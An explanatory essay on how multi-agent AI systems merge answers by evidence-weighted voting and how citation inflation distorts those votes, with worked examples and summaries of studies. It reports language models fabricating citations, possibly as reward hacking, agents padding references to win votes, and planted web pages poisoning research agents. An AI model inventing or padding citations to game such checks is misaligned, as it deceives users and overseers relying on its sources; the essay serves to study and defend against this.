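# Citation inflation in evidence-weighted consensus among AI agents

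## How AI agents vote on an answer and how citations can distort the vote

Some AI systems put the same question to several AI agents and merge their replies into one answer. An agent here is a language model set to work on a task, often with tools such as web search. The rule for merging the replies is called aggregation. The simplest rule counts how many agents gave each answer, while others give some agents more weight. Under evidence-weighted aggregation, an answer counts for more when its cited evidence scores higher on some measure of credibility.

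Citation inflation occurs when an answer gains weight from citations that do not support it. The cited paper may not exist, or the citation may point to a real page about something else. Most of the evidence on this problem concerns single models that write citations, language models that grade other models' answers, and debates among agents. Much less of it concerns votes in which citations set the weights.

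### Why a system asks several agents

The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives four reasons for using more than one agent. Agents can specialize, work in parallel, and catch one another's mistakes, and a group may do things that no member could do alone. For a question with one right answer, catching mistakes matters most. If a lone agent makes up a fact, nothing contradicts it, but a second agent can work the problem again from the start.

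The benefit can be large even when the agents are copies of one model. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran five copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on seven benchmarks and took the most common answer. Average accuracy rose from 72.1% for one agent to 76.9% for the vote. The gain varied widely across benchmarks. Accuracy on arithmetic rose from 81% to 99%, while accuracy on professional medicine questions rose by less than one percentage point.

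Choi and colleagues also proved a result that explains the appeal of voting. If agents answer independently, and each is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, the chance that the right answer gets the most votes approaches certainty as the number of agents grows. This holds even if each agent is wrong more often than right, as long as its errors are spread across different wrong answers. The result depends heavily on independence. Roitman warns that majority voting is vulnerable when agents share a base model, because they may then make the same mistakes. If five agents all misremember the same fact, their votes are worth about as much as one agent's. The degree to which agents are wrong on the same questions is usually called error correlation.

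### Ways to combine the answers

In a majority vote, each agent gets one vote and the most common answer wins. "Majority" often means plurality here, so the winning answer does not need more than half the votes.

Confidence-weighted voting weights each agent's vote by how sure the agent is, often using a number the agent reports itself. Language models tend to overstate their confidence, so some systems shrink the reported numbers before using them as weights. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment in which the corrected weights did slightly better than both the raw weights and a plain majority vote.

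Another method uses an LLM judge, a separate language model that reads the answers or arguments and chooses among them, or writes a new answer from the best parts. This method doesn't need explicit weights. Anything in the text that influences the judge can affect the result, and that may include a row of references.

In a debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Debate still needs a way to choose the final answer, usually a vote or a judge. It may add less than its popularity suggests. When Choi and colleagues let each of the five Qwen agents see all the others' answers, average accuracy after two rounds was 73.8%, compared with 76.9% when the same model voted without discussion. These were small models from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

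The best count of how often designers use each rule comes from *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of debate systems that reviewed 141 studies and found 151 distinct designs. Its searches ended in July 2025. The agents decided collectively in 52.3% of the designs, and a judge decided in 39.1%. The rest mixed the two or did something else. Only 97 of the 151 designs had a formal rule for reaching the final answer.

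| Rule for the final answer | Share of the 97 designs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.4% |
| Consensus (agents talk until they agree) | 20.6% |
| A judge evaluates the arguments | 13.4% |
| Scoring (agents grade or rank the answers) | 10.3% |
| Weighted vote | 5.2% |
| Average of numerical answers | 4.1% |

In the five designs that make up the 5.2%, the weights Motger and colleagues describe come from factors such as an agent's confidence or its consistency from round to round, not from a count of its citations. Judged arguments are more common, at thirteen designs, and there a citation can sway the judge without being given a formal weight. *MADIAVE* (2025), which presents a debate system for extracting attributes, deliberately uses equal weights but lists weights based on "measurable evidence quality" as future work.

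The survey covers published research on debate. It leaves out systems that vote once without discussion, and it does not show what companies run in their products.

### The weighted vote and where evidence enters

All the voting rules above are versions of one formula. Give each agent i a weight wᵢ. The score of an answer a is the sum of the weights of the agents that gave it:

V(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[aᵢ = a]

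The bracket equals 1 if agent i answered a, and 0 otherwise. The answer with the largest V wins. If every weight is the same, the formula reduces to a majority vote.

If the system knew how often each agent is right, it could calculate exactly how much weight each should get. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives these weights for questions with K possible answers, giving an agent with accuracy x a weight of ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)). On a yes-or-no question, an agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4. The better agent should therefore outvote five of the weaker ones, provided that they all err independently. Large differences in weight can be justified if they reflect large differences in reliability.

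Nobody knows how accurate each agent is on a given question, so designers use a stand-in, such as the agent's confidence or its evidence score, which is the number a system assigns to the sources offered for an answer. The evidence score enters the formula only through wᵢ, either as the whole weight or as a bonus added to a basic vote. The vote will be better than a headcount to the extent that agents with higher evidence scores are right more often, and it will be worse if something other than accuracy raises the scores.

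Kook, So and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, built a vote of this kind for agents that search the web. They ran the same agent eight times on each question and weighted each run by how many of the words in its final answer also appeared in the best-matching document it had retrieved. If that document contained 80% of the answer's words, the run got a weight of 0.8. They tested an agent called Tongyi-DeepResearch on a benchmark of hard search questions. A simple majority was right 62.0% of the time, a vote weighted by the model's internal confidence 65.7%, and the vote weighted by overlap 71.1%. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the overlap weights beat the simple majority every time and beat or tied the confidence weights.

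That is decent evidence that a score drawn from sources can track accuracy. But the weight used by Kook and colleagues measures only whether an answer matches what the agent read, not whether that material was true or came from someone who would know. An answer copied word for word from a mistaken page would get the highest score.

Other scoring schemes try to grade the sources themselves, usually by giving an LLM judge a rubric. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), the judge assesses how an agent weighed its sources by such factors as authority, recency and type of evidence. An agent passes if it names the source it relied on and gives a principled reason for choosing it, for example when it prefers a drug regulator's approval letter to an older blog post. It also passes if it admits that the evidence is insufficient to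 decide.

Commercial products use similar criteria. The Microsoft blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes two features that the company's research agent, Researcher, gained in March 2026. Council gives one question to an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, and a judge model then summarizes where the two reports agree and differ. Critique has a second model review the first one's draft, favoring reputable sources suited to the subject and requiring precise citations for every key claim. Neither feature takes a vote, so neither is strictly evidence-weighted aggregation, but a preference for well-sourced text already shapes the output of a product in which several models work on one question.

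### Four kinds of bad citation

An evidence score can rise for bad reasons in four ways, and they call for different checks.

The crudest form of citation inflation is the invented reference, a citation to a work or web page that never existed. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) treats a real paper cited with the wrong year or journal as a real citation with a clerical error. A real title paired with another paper's authors counts as fabricated, since no such work exists. An existence check, which looks up the work and compares the details, can in principle catch fabricated references.

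A misread source exists but does not support the answer's claim. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the forms this takes: the answer drops a critical qualifier, reverses the direction of a finding, or attaches the claim to a context that changes its meaning. Sometimes the claim is not in the source. Looking up the title will not reveal these errors. That takes a support check, in which a person or program reads the cited passage and compares it with the claim.

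A source can also be unsuitable, meaning that it is real but of a kind too weak for the question. It can pass both an existence check and a support check, because the page may say exactly what the answer says it does. Seo and colleagues give the example of a medical question answered from a personal blog. The same blog might be a good source for a cooking question, so they score each source by subject and type together instead of giving blogs a fixed grade.

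Planted sources are the hardest to catch by inspecting the citation. These are real pages or papers that somebody published so that AI systems would find and repeat them. The page exists, the quotation is accurate, and the source may well look respectable. There may also be copies of it online. The grading rubric in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) gives an agent no marks for evidence quality if it counts reposts as independent evidence, and full marks only if it weights evidence by quality rather than by the number of pages. An independent retrieval check, a fresh search that ignores the sources the agent supplied, may find evidence against a planted claim, but it may also find the same planted page.

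A citation can belong to more than one of these groups. For example, an agent may misread a blog that was already too weak a source for the question.

### Accident, habit and gaming

A bad citation adds the same amount to V(a) whether it is deliberate or accidental. But the cause affects which remedy is appropriate and whether several agents are likely to err together.

The innocent explanation for an invented citation is that the model cannot recall or find the right reference, so it produces the most plausible substitute. If this were the full explanation, better search tools and more capable models should fix the problem, and how often models invent citations should depend only on how hard the real ones are to produce.

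Another possibility is that training teaches models to invent citations. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that graders prefer. A grader who likes sourced answers but does not look up the sources will reward a fake reference as readily as a real one. Naboulsi tested this with 900 questions on case law, science and medicine, using open models saved at several stages of training. The most telling experiment changed only the prompt. Among models that had received the further training, asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with an invented citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer, without mentioning sources, raised it only to 45%.

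So asking for citations itself leads models to invent them, and ignorance alone does not explain the pattern. It is less clear whether a reward during training is to blame. Naboulsi had predicted that the later training would increase invention most on questions whose real sources exist but are obscure, where the incentive to invent should be greatest, but this did not happen. The study's verdict on reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy while doing worse at the thing the proxy stands for, is "possibly, but not proven". Obedience could also explain the results, since the prompt asked for references. The study does not claim that the models meant to deceive anyone, and its design could not show that they did.

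Someone with a stake in the result can deliberately game the vote, even without running any of the agents. One method is generative engine optimization, which shapes web content so that AI systems will retrieve, summarize or cite it, much as search engine optimization aims for a high place in search results. Plenty of it is ordinary marketing, but the same methods can promote a false claim. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations, often rely on surprisingly few user-written pages for many questions about money, medicine and shopping. Somebody who can write on those pages may therefore influence many answers at once. Developers could also game a vote by tuning an agent to pad its answers with references, if references gave an answer more weight.

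Accidental errors by separate agents should tend to scatter over different wrong answers, and voting copes well with scattered errors. It copes less well with a habit from training, because every agent built on the same model shares it, and Motger and colleagues found that most debate systems build all their agents on one model. A planted page can be even worse, because it may push several agents toward the same wrong answer and give each of them a citation to support it.

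### A five-agent example

Suppose a system gives each agent a weight of 1, plus 0.5 for every citation that looks credible (these numbers are hypothetical). Of five agents answering a question, three give the right answer and cite one source each, while the other two give the same wrong answer and cite four each.

Each of the three agents with the right answer has a weight of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, for a total of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The two agents with the wrong answer each have a weight of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, for a total of 2 × 3 = 6. The wrong answer wins by 6 to 4.5, although it would have lost an unweighted vote by three to two.

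To win, the wrong side needs a total above 4.5, so each of its two agents needs a weight above 4.5 / 2 = 2.25. Two citations give a weight of only 2, so each agent needs three, which give 2.5.

| Citations counted per wrong agent | Weight of each | Wrong side's total | Right side's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | Right answer |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | Right answer |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 4.5 | Wrong answer |
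| 4 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | Wrong answer |

If a checker reviews the references before the vote and removes three of each wrong agent's four citations, the wrong side falls to 2 × 1.5 = 3 and loses. Removing two of the four would also be enough, because the wrong side would then have 4, but removing only one would leave it with 5 and it would still win. If the checker removed three citations from each wrong agent but also removed each right agent's single good citation, the vote would end in a 3–3 tie.

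The size of the bonus matters as much as the number of citations. When the wrong agents cite four sources each and the right ones cite one each, as here, the wrong pair wins if the bonus per citation is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, the two sides tie at 3.6. With a bonus of 0.5, a single wrong agent could beat all three right ones by citing eight sources, which would give it a weight of 5. The designer would have to cap the weight to prevent this.

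A minority should sometimes win, because a weighted vote that never overturned the headcount would be pointless. The method of Kook and colleagues gained most over confidence weights, by up to 35%, on questions where only one or two of the eight runs had the right answer. The same arithmetic that lets a correct minority win there lets two padded answers beat three sound ones here.

People who accept all this still disagree about what should give an answer more weight. Some would give more weight to answers that cite evidence, since sources carry information about who is right. Others would count a citation only after a check confirms that the source exists and supports the claim. A third group would base weight on something an agent cannot write into its own answer, such as its record on past questions or the result of a new search.

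## The case for giving more weight to answers that cite evidence

Suppose five agents are asked when a drug was approved. One finds the regulator's approval letter, and the other four answer from memory. A headcount gives all five answers equal weight. Supporters of evidence-weighted aggregation argue that this wastes information. Citations show which agents are better informed, so a rule that ignores citations will be wrong more often than necessary.

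### The best weights for two estimates

Statistics has an exact version of this argument. Suppose two agents estimate the length of a river. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, but the first agent's estimate x₁ is typically off by 10 km and the second agent's estimate x₂ by 30 km. The system reports a weighted average, w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂. The average squared error of the result, its variance, is

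Var = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two estimates, here 10² = 100 and 30² = 900. The variance is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero:

2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² = 0, so w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each estimate should therefore get a weight proportional to one divided by its variance, a method called inverse-variance weighting. In the example, w = 900/1000 = 0.9. The weighted average then has a variance of 0.81 × 100 + 0.01 × 900 = 90, a typical error of about 9.5 km. A plain average has a variance of (100 + 900)/4 = 250, a typical error of about 15.8 km. The plain average is less accurate than the first agent's estimate alone, while the weighted average is more accurate than either agent's estimate.

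Any w above 0.5, up to and including 1, beats the plain average here, so the weights don't have to be exact. But they do have to favor the better agent, and a system that has only an evidence score will sometimes favor the wrong one. The table shows how much worse the result is when that happens, and how often the score must pick the better agent for weighting to do as well as a plain average.

| Weight on the agent with the higher score | Variance if that agent is the better one | Variance if it is the worse one | How often the score must be right to break even |
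|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 250 | – |
| 0.7 | 130 | 450 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 730 | 75% |

So a fairly poor score can still be useful if the weight is cautious. If the score is right 75% of the time, the best weight is 0.7, which reduces the average variance to 210, while a weight of 0.9 would not reduce it at all.

### Why equal agents can deserve unequal votes

When agents choose among fixed answers instead of estimating a number, the log-odds weights from *Beyond Majority Voting* play the same role. The paper proves that if the agents err independently, no other rule that uses only their answers and their known accuracies is right more often on average. So a simple majority is best when all the agents are equally accurate. This seems to weaken the case for evidence weighting, since many systems run copies of one model, which are equally accurate on average.

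But copies that are equal on average can differ a lot on a particular question, because one may find the right page while another misses it. Kook and colleagues tested search agents that were copies of this kind, and the evidence-weighted vote still beat the simple majority by 0.6 to 10 percentage points. This is consistent with the theorem, because an evidence score adds information that the answers and average accuracies do not contain.

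One of the benchmarks lists the documents that support each right answer. Runs that answered correctly had fetched 94% of those documents on average, compared with 31% for runs that answered wrongly. The evidence score also correlated more strongly with the share of supporting documents fetched (0.57) than the model's internal confidence did (0.36). Internal confidence is less reliable in search agents because once a page is in the model's context, the model assigns a high probability to words it copies from that page, whether or not they answer the question.

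This is probably the best empirical argument for weighting by evidence. An agent's past record describes its average performance, while the evidence it cites bears on the question at hand.

### Learning which sources to trust

Researchers were scoring the reliability of sources long before language models could cite them. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) reviews methods for combining conflicting data by estimating how reliable each source is. The estimate is circular, because a source is reliable if its facts are right, and a fact is probably right if reliable sources state it. The usual solution is to start with a guess and update the two estimates in turn until they stop changing.

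In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) did this at Google with 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from the web, such as Barack Obama's nationality. In the basic version, every source starts with an assumed accuracy of 0.8. The program calculates how probable each stated value is, given the accuracy of the sources that state it. It then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts that source states, and repeats both steps. The full version also estimates whether the software misread the page, because misreadings were far more common than errors on the pages themselves.

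The resulting scores covered 119 million pages and had almost no relation to PageRank, which measures a page's standing by the links pointing to it. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by trust. Dong and colleagues also checked 100 sites with high trust scores by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so popularity is a poor guide to accuracy, at least for simple facts. A remaining problem was that some sites copy from others, and nobody could detect this across billions of sources.

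Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, applied the same idea to language models. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means that a model answers from documents it has looked up. In their system, Reliability-Aware RAG, the voters are sources: one model answers the question several times, each time using documents from a single source. The system learns the weights in advance from a set of questions, without being given the right answers:

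1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. Answer each question by a weighted vote.
3. Set each source's reliability, r, to the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out questions on which it has nothing relevant.
4. Change its weight to N·r − 1, where N is the number of sources, and go back to step 2 until the weights stop changing.

With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1 and a reliability of 0.1 gives −0.1, so an unreliable source has almost no influence. For a new question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable, stops once four have given a relevant answer, and takes the weighted vote of those four.

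A source could also earn undeserved credit if the model ignores an irrelevant document and answers correctly from memory. To prevent this, if the documents don't support an answer, a filter replaces it with "I don't know". In a test where the unreliable sources rarely had anything relevant, removing the filter cut accuracy from 53.7% to 49.0%.

The main experiments used artificial sources. In the results below, which come from a benchmark of questions people had typed into Google, reliable sources had a 90% chance of giving true information and unreliable ones had a 10% chance.

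| Unreliable sources among the nine | Majority vote | Reliability-Aware RAG | Vote using the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 68.6% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

Weighting gained nothing when nearly all the sources were good, but gained 23 points when seven of the nine were bad. The estimated weights did about as well as the true ones.

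The method depends heavily on errors being scattered. It starts from a headcount, and it could pick out the two good sources among nine in this experiment because the seven bad ones did not agree with one another. Each bad source chose independently among nine wrong answers, and every source covered only 60% of the questions. The right answer therefore gets about 1.5 votes on average in the first round, and each wrong answer gets about 0.4. If all seven bad sources had given the same wrong answer, it would have received about 3.8 votes and usually won the first round. The next step would then have raised the weights of the sources that gave it.

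Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on real people. They estimated the reliability of two politicians and one account on X by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, while the true shares of accurate claims were 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738. The method works less well on specialized topics, where there are few other sources to compare. It would also be slow to react if someone hacked a reliable account and used it to spread falsehoods.

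### Scoring each piece of evidence

A system can also grade evidence as it arrives, which doesn't require a past record. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, built a fact-checker of this kind. Given a claim and up to ten pieces of evidence, a language model decides whether each piece supports the claim, refutes it or is irrelevant. It also gives each piece four scores from 0 to 1:

- how directly it addresses the claim;
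- how well its names, dates, places and numbers match the claim;
- how reliable it is, which includes the authority of the source and any ratings from users;
- how much factual content it has, as opposed to repeated rumors or headlines.

The quality of a piece of evidence is the average of its four scores. CoVer adds up the quality on each side, and the side with the higher total wins, with ties going to "refuted". It then discards low-quality evidence and asks the model whether the rest supports the claim. A verdict of "supported" must pass one more check.

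Reliability counts for only a quarter of the score, so a page with zero reliability and full marks on everything else gets 0.75. Two such pages total 1.5, which outweighs one perfect piece of evidence on the other side. The number of sources therefore still matters a great deal.

CoVer was more accurate than the five main rival methods on all seven test sets. On one set of claims with conflicting evidence from the web, it scored 88.4% against 84.0% for the next best method. Its results were weaker on a set of disputed posts from X. It scored 86.0% there against 82.8% for Confact, but the difference was not statistically significant, and answering "refuted" every time would have scored 81.5%. On the same posts, Confact had the higher balanced accuracy, which counts the two possible verdicts equally, with 76.1% against CoVer's 64.5%.

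These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the weights, because the rival methods differ from CoVer in many other ways. When Zhang and colleagues removed the whole stage that judges and adds up the evidence, accuracy fell to 69.0% on the disputed posts and from 88.5% to 42.5% on a task of picking the better user-written note. Guessing would have scored 50% on that task, so the removal probably broke the system instead of turning it into an unweighted vote.

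Other designs choose their criteria differently. *ConflictRAG* (2026) ranks conflicting sources on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other sources. A criterion gets more weight when the sources differ more on it, whether or not it predicts the truth. *ConflictRAG* itself warns that consistency may favor a wrong majority. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a sensible protection against copying, counting evidence with a shared origin only once. But the weighing of multiple sources was switched off in the published benchmark run.

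*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) takes the simplest approach and assigns a fixed reliability to each type of source. On 120 health documents, this raised the share of relevant documents among the top five results from 48% to 72%. It was much less effective at keeping out documents written to mislead, which the system retrieved at an average rate of 0.28, down from 0.32.

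The design closest to a weighted vote among agents comes from Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST Agents*. Four agents with different instructions, such as a strict legalist and a causal skeptic, judge the same evidence. Each gets a trust score:

trust = 0.4 × (average retrieval score) + 0.4 × (agent's confidence) + 0.2 (if it finished without an error)

The system then multiplies trust by confidence again to get the weight of each agent's vote. All four agents read the same evidence, so their retrieval scores are the same and their weights differ mostly because of confidence. The system answered "uncertain" about 82% of the time. Its accuracy was 49.5% when "uncertain" counted as false and 52.0% when it counted as true. Gaddam and colleagues did not compare the weighted vote with an unweighted one.

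### How much there is to gain

An anonymous draft, *Reliable Disagreement Resolution in Multi-Agent Systems*, compares evidence-weighted aggregation with simple averaging in a simulation. The agents are random number generators, not language models. Each one draws an evidence score e between 0 and 1 and gives a numerical answer with a random error, whose typical size is

σ = 2(1 − q)(1.5 − e)

where q is the general quality of the evidence. Better evidence therefore means a smaller error by construction. If q is 0.8, an agent with an evidence score of 0.9 has a typical error of 0.24, and one with a score of 0.5 has a typical error of 0.40.

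Weighting each answer by its evidence score gave a mean error of 0.178, about 3% lower than the 0.184 from simple averaging, under conditions that guaranteed the score was informative. The weights were less unequal than under the inverse-variance rule. The first agent in the example would get 1.8 times the weight of the second, compared with 2.8 times under that rule if their errors were independent. More unequal weights might have reduced the error further. But the simulation had no adversarial agents, and no agent could raise its evidence score without also becoming more accurate, so the results don't show whether the method would survive citation inflation.

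### Who controls the score

All these designs assume that the evidence score tracks accuracy and that the agent being scored does not control it. Work by Kook and colleagues and by Hwang and colleagues gives reasonable support to the first assumption. The second is harder to defend, and some designs rely on it more than others.

In Kook and colleagues' system, the score depends on a record of the pages the search tool returned, so an agent cannot raise it just by sounding sure. Adding up to 16 irrelevant documents to each run did not change the vote. But Kook and colleagues acknowledge that planted documents would raise the scores of runs that copied from them. Even without planted documents, the vote chose a wrong answer on 26 of the 616 questions where at least one run was right. In 24 of those cases, a wrong run had found pages on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion.

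CoVer grades text that somebody else wrote, which gives the agent less control and the publisher more. Zhang and colleagues note that misinformation on social media often imitates an authoritative style. In *TRUST Agents*, each agent reports the confidence that largely determines its weight. An agent has the most control when each credible-looking citation earns a bonus, as in the earlier five-agent example.

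The inverse-variance argument does not cover that last case. The variance of an estimate depends on how the agent arrived at it, and adding a footnote does not reduce it. Once agents can change their scores without changing their accuracy, the score may stop being informative, a problem studied in the theory of manipulable scores. Supporters of evidence weighting can reply that this is a reason to choose a better score or a smaller weight, since counting all agents equally would still waste what the best-informed agent knows. In the river example, a weight of 0.7 beats the plain average as long as the score picks the better agent more than 62.5% of the time. If padded citations push the rate below that, the plain average is better.

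## The case for counting a citation only after it has been checked

An agent can write a convincing reference in one line, whether or not the work exists. People who want citations checked before they count therefore treat an unchecked one as just another assertion by the agent. They argue that it should add nothing to an answer's weight until something other than the agent has examined the source. Economists have long studied when a listener should believe an interested party, and their results support much of this view.

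### Free talk and verifiable evidence

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who advises a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Sending the advice does not itself lower the sender's payoff, and the receiver cannot verify it. Economists call this cheap talk. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies.

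Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver picks the middle of whatever range it believes, and the sender wants a choice that is higher than the truth by an amount b. If the sender can say only "low" or "high", the dividing line c must be a point where it doesn't care which it says. "Low" leads to a choice of c/2 and "high" to (1 + c)/2, so the sender's ideal choice, c + b, must lie halfway between them:

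c + b = (1 + 2c)/4, so c = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, the sender can credibly say only whether the number is above or below 0.3. If b is 0.25 or more, no such cutoff exists and the receiver learns nothing.

An agent that wants to win the vote regardless of the truth shares even fewer interests with the receiver. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, apply this reasoning to debates in which each agent gains only by persuading the judge. They prove that such a debate always has an equilibrium in which the arguments contain no information about the right answer. This is a worst case, and debates can do better in practice, but the transcripts they studied contained made-up evidence.

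If citations raise an answer's weight and take no effort to add, agents with wrong answers will add as many as agents with right ones. The number of citations then wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a sensible system would ignore them all. Agents that add citations out of a habit from training could have the same effect as agents that pad their answers deliberately.

The outcome is different if the receiver can verify the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981, in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose five agents hold evidence of quality 1 to 5, and each can either show it or stay silent. If all are silent, the system assumes the average, 3, so the agents with 4 and 5 gain by showing theirs. The average among the silent agents then falls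 to 2, so the agent with 3 gains by showing its evidence too. The agent with 2 follows, leaving only the agent with 1 silent. Silence therefore reveals weak evidence, and the system learns a lot without forcing anyone to disclose. But this works only if showing evidence takes little effort and agents cannot show false evidence, and for citations only a check can ensure the second condition.

### When there is time to check only some citations

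Real systems may not be able to check every citation. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can verify only part of what a speaker says. In one example, an employer wants to hire a worker only if he did well in both of his previous jobs, but has time to interview only one former employer.

No rule gets every case right. A worker with one good record can say whatever a worker with two good records says to get hired. If the employer calls the first job, a worker who did well only there will pass, and the same is true of the second job. If the employer hires nobody, the worker with two good records is turned down. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the probabilities of a mistake on these three workers always add up to at least 1.

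Some rules are still much better than others. In another of their examples, the speaker knows three facts, each equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable. The listener should accept if at least two are favorable, but can check only one. Similarly, an answer might deserve credit if at least two of its three sources support it, when the system has time to read only one.

The best rule is to ask the speaker to name two favorable facts, check one of them at random, and accept the speaker if it is favorable. A speaker who deserves to be accepted always passes, and one with no favorable facts always fails. A speaker with only one favorable fact names it along with a false one and passes half the time. Three of the eight equally likely cases have exactly one favorable fact, so the expected number of mistakes across the eight is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.

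| Listener's rule | Expected mistakes in eight cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 4 | 50% |
| Best rule without random choice | 2 | 25% |
| Speaker names two, listener checks one at random | 1.5 | 18.75% |

In a vote, agents should therefore commit to their citations before the system picks which ones to check. If the system always checked the first citation, an agent would put its one sound source first.

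An agent should also lose more than the bonus for one citation when that citation fails a check. In the earlier five-agent example, each citation earned a bonus of 0.5, and two wrong agents with four citations each beat three right agents with one each. Suppose all the wrong agents' citations are fake and the system checks one citation per agent. If the system removes only the failed citations, each wrong agent still has a weight of 2.5, and the pair wins 5 to 4.5. If one failure cancels an agent's whole bonus, the pair loses 4.5 to 2.

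This rule also removes the average gain from padding. An agent with g genuine citations and f fake ones survives a single random check with probability g/(g + f). Its expected bonus is

0.5(g + f) × g/(g + f) = 0.5g

which is what the genuine citations would have earned alone. With two checks, adding fakes to genuine citations lowers the expected bonus. An agent might still gamble on a fake if only a large bonus could win the vote. And the calculation assumes that checks never err, as Glazer and Rubinstein do. A checker that sometimes fails sound citations would cancel the bonuses of honest agents too.

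A system could also let each agent choose its best source for checking, provided that it sets a higher threshold for acceptance. In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein, a listener should accept if two scores, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, add up to at least 1. A listener who always checks the same score and accepts if it is at least 1/2 is wrong 25% of the time. Letting the speaker choose which score is checked, and accepting if it is at least 2/3, reduces this to about 17%.

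### What software can settle and what needs judgment

Together, an existence check and a support check come down to four questions:

1. Does the identifier, such as a web address or DOI (a permanent code for a published work), lead to a real document?
2. Do the title, authors and date match?
3. Does the quoted passage appear in the document?
4. Does the passage support the claim?

The first three questions have exact answers, so advocates of this approach would leave them to ordinary software. A program that compares two strings of text gives the same result every time, and if it makes a mistake, a developer can find the rule responsible. Using a language model instead would add a source of error for no benefit. Advocates would use the model only for the fourth question, which requires understanding the passage.

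Checkers cannot skip that question because, as Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, search tools often retrieve papers by similarity of topic. A search for evidence that a treatment reduces a symptom may return a paper that found no such effect, because the paper mentions the same treatment and symptom. Such a citation could pass the first three tests.

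The reliability of the check also depends on what the judging model reads. Rasheed and colleagues observe that reviewer agents often work from the same evidence trail as the agent that wrote the report. They can confirm that the report matches that trail, but they miss earlier mistakes, such as a badly chosen source. A better design would fetch the cited document again and show the model only the claim and the relevant passage, without the writing agent's summary.

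### Verified, rejected and unresolved

The system marks a citation as verified if it passes every required check, rejected if a check finds a fault, and unresolved if the checks cannot be completed. This last case might occur because the page is behind a paywall, the server is down or the passage is ambiguous.

Only verified citations should add weight to an answer. Suppose a verified citation added 0.5 and an unresolved one added 0.25. Eight references that nobody could open would then add 2, as much as four verified ones. Agents would have a reason to cite obscure books and dead links, because they could gain weight without passing a check.

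An unresolved citation should not count as a rejected one. Unlike a fake reference, a paywalled source is no reason to distrust the agent's other references. When a citation is unresolved, the agent should lose only the bonus for that citation and keep its basic vote.

### Agent-as-a-Verifier

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is the most developed recent system along these lines, though it checks the work of computer agents rather than citations. It breaks an agent's work into claims and works out which claims depend on which. Language models propose checks, run them and review the results, but an ordinary program calculates every verdict. A check that crashes or times out never counts in the agent's favor.

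Each claim first gets a status from its own checks:

- refuted, if a required check shows that it is false;
- verified, if every check holds;
- partial, if some checks are impossible to carry out and the rest hold;
- unverified, in other cases, such as when a check breaks down.

The program ranks these statuses from worst to best as refuted, unverified, partial and verified. Each claim gets the lowest of its own status and the statuses of the claims it depends on. A claim that passes all its checks but depends on one verified claim and one unverified claim is therefore unverified.

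Unlike a sum of bonuses, this rule would make padding citations useless, because adding another source could never raise a claim's status. It would be too harsh if the sources were alternatives, though, because a claim with four good sources and one dead link does not depend on the dead link.

Sun and colleagues exempt the final result from the weakest-status rule, because a flawed argument can still reach a right answer. A separate model, without access to the agent's account of its work, generates requirements from the task, and the system checks the result directly against them. If the only evidence comes from the agent's own record, the result stays unverified. If the evidence is real but limited, the result gets a fifth status, supported, just below verified.

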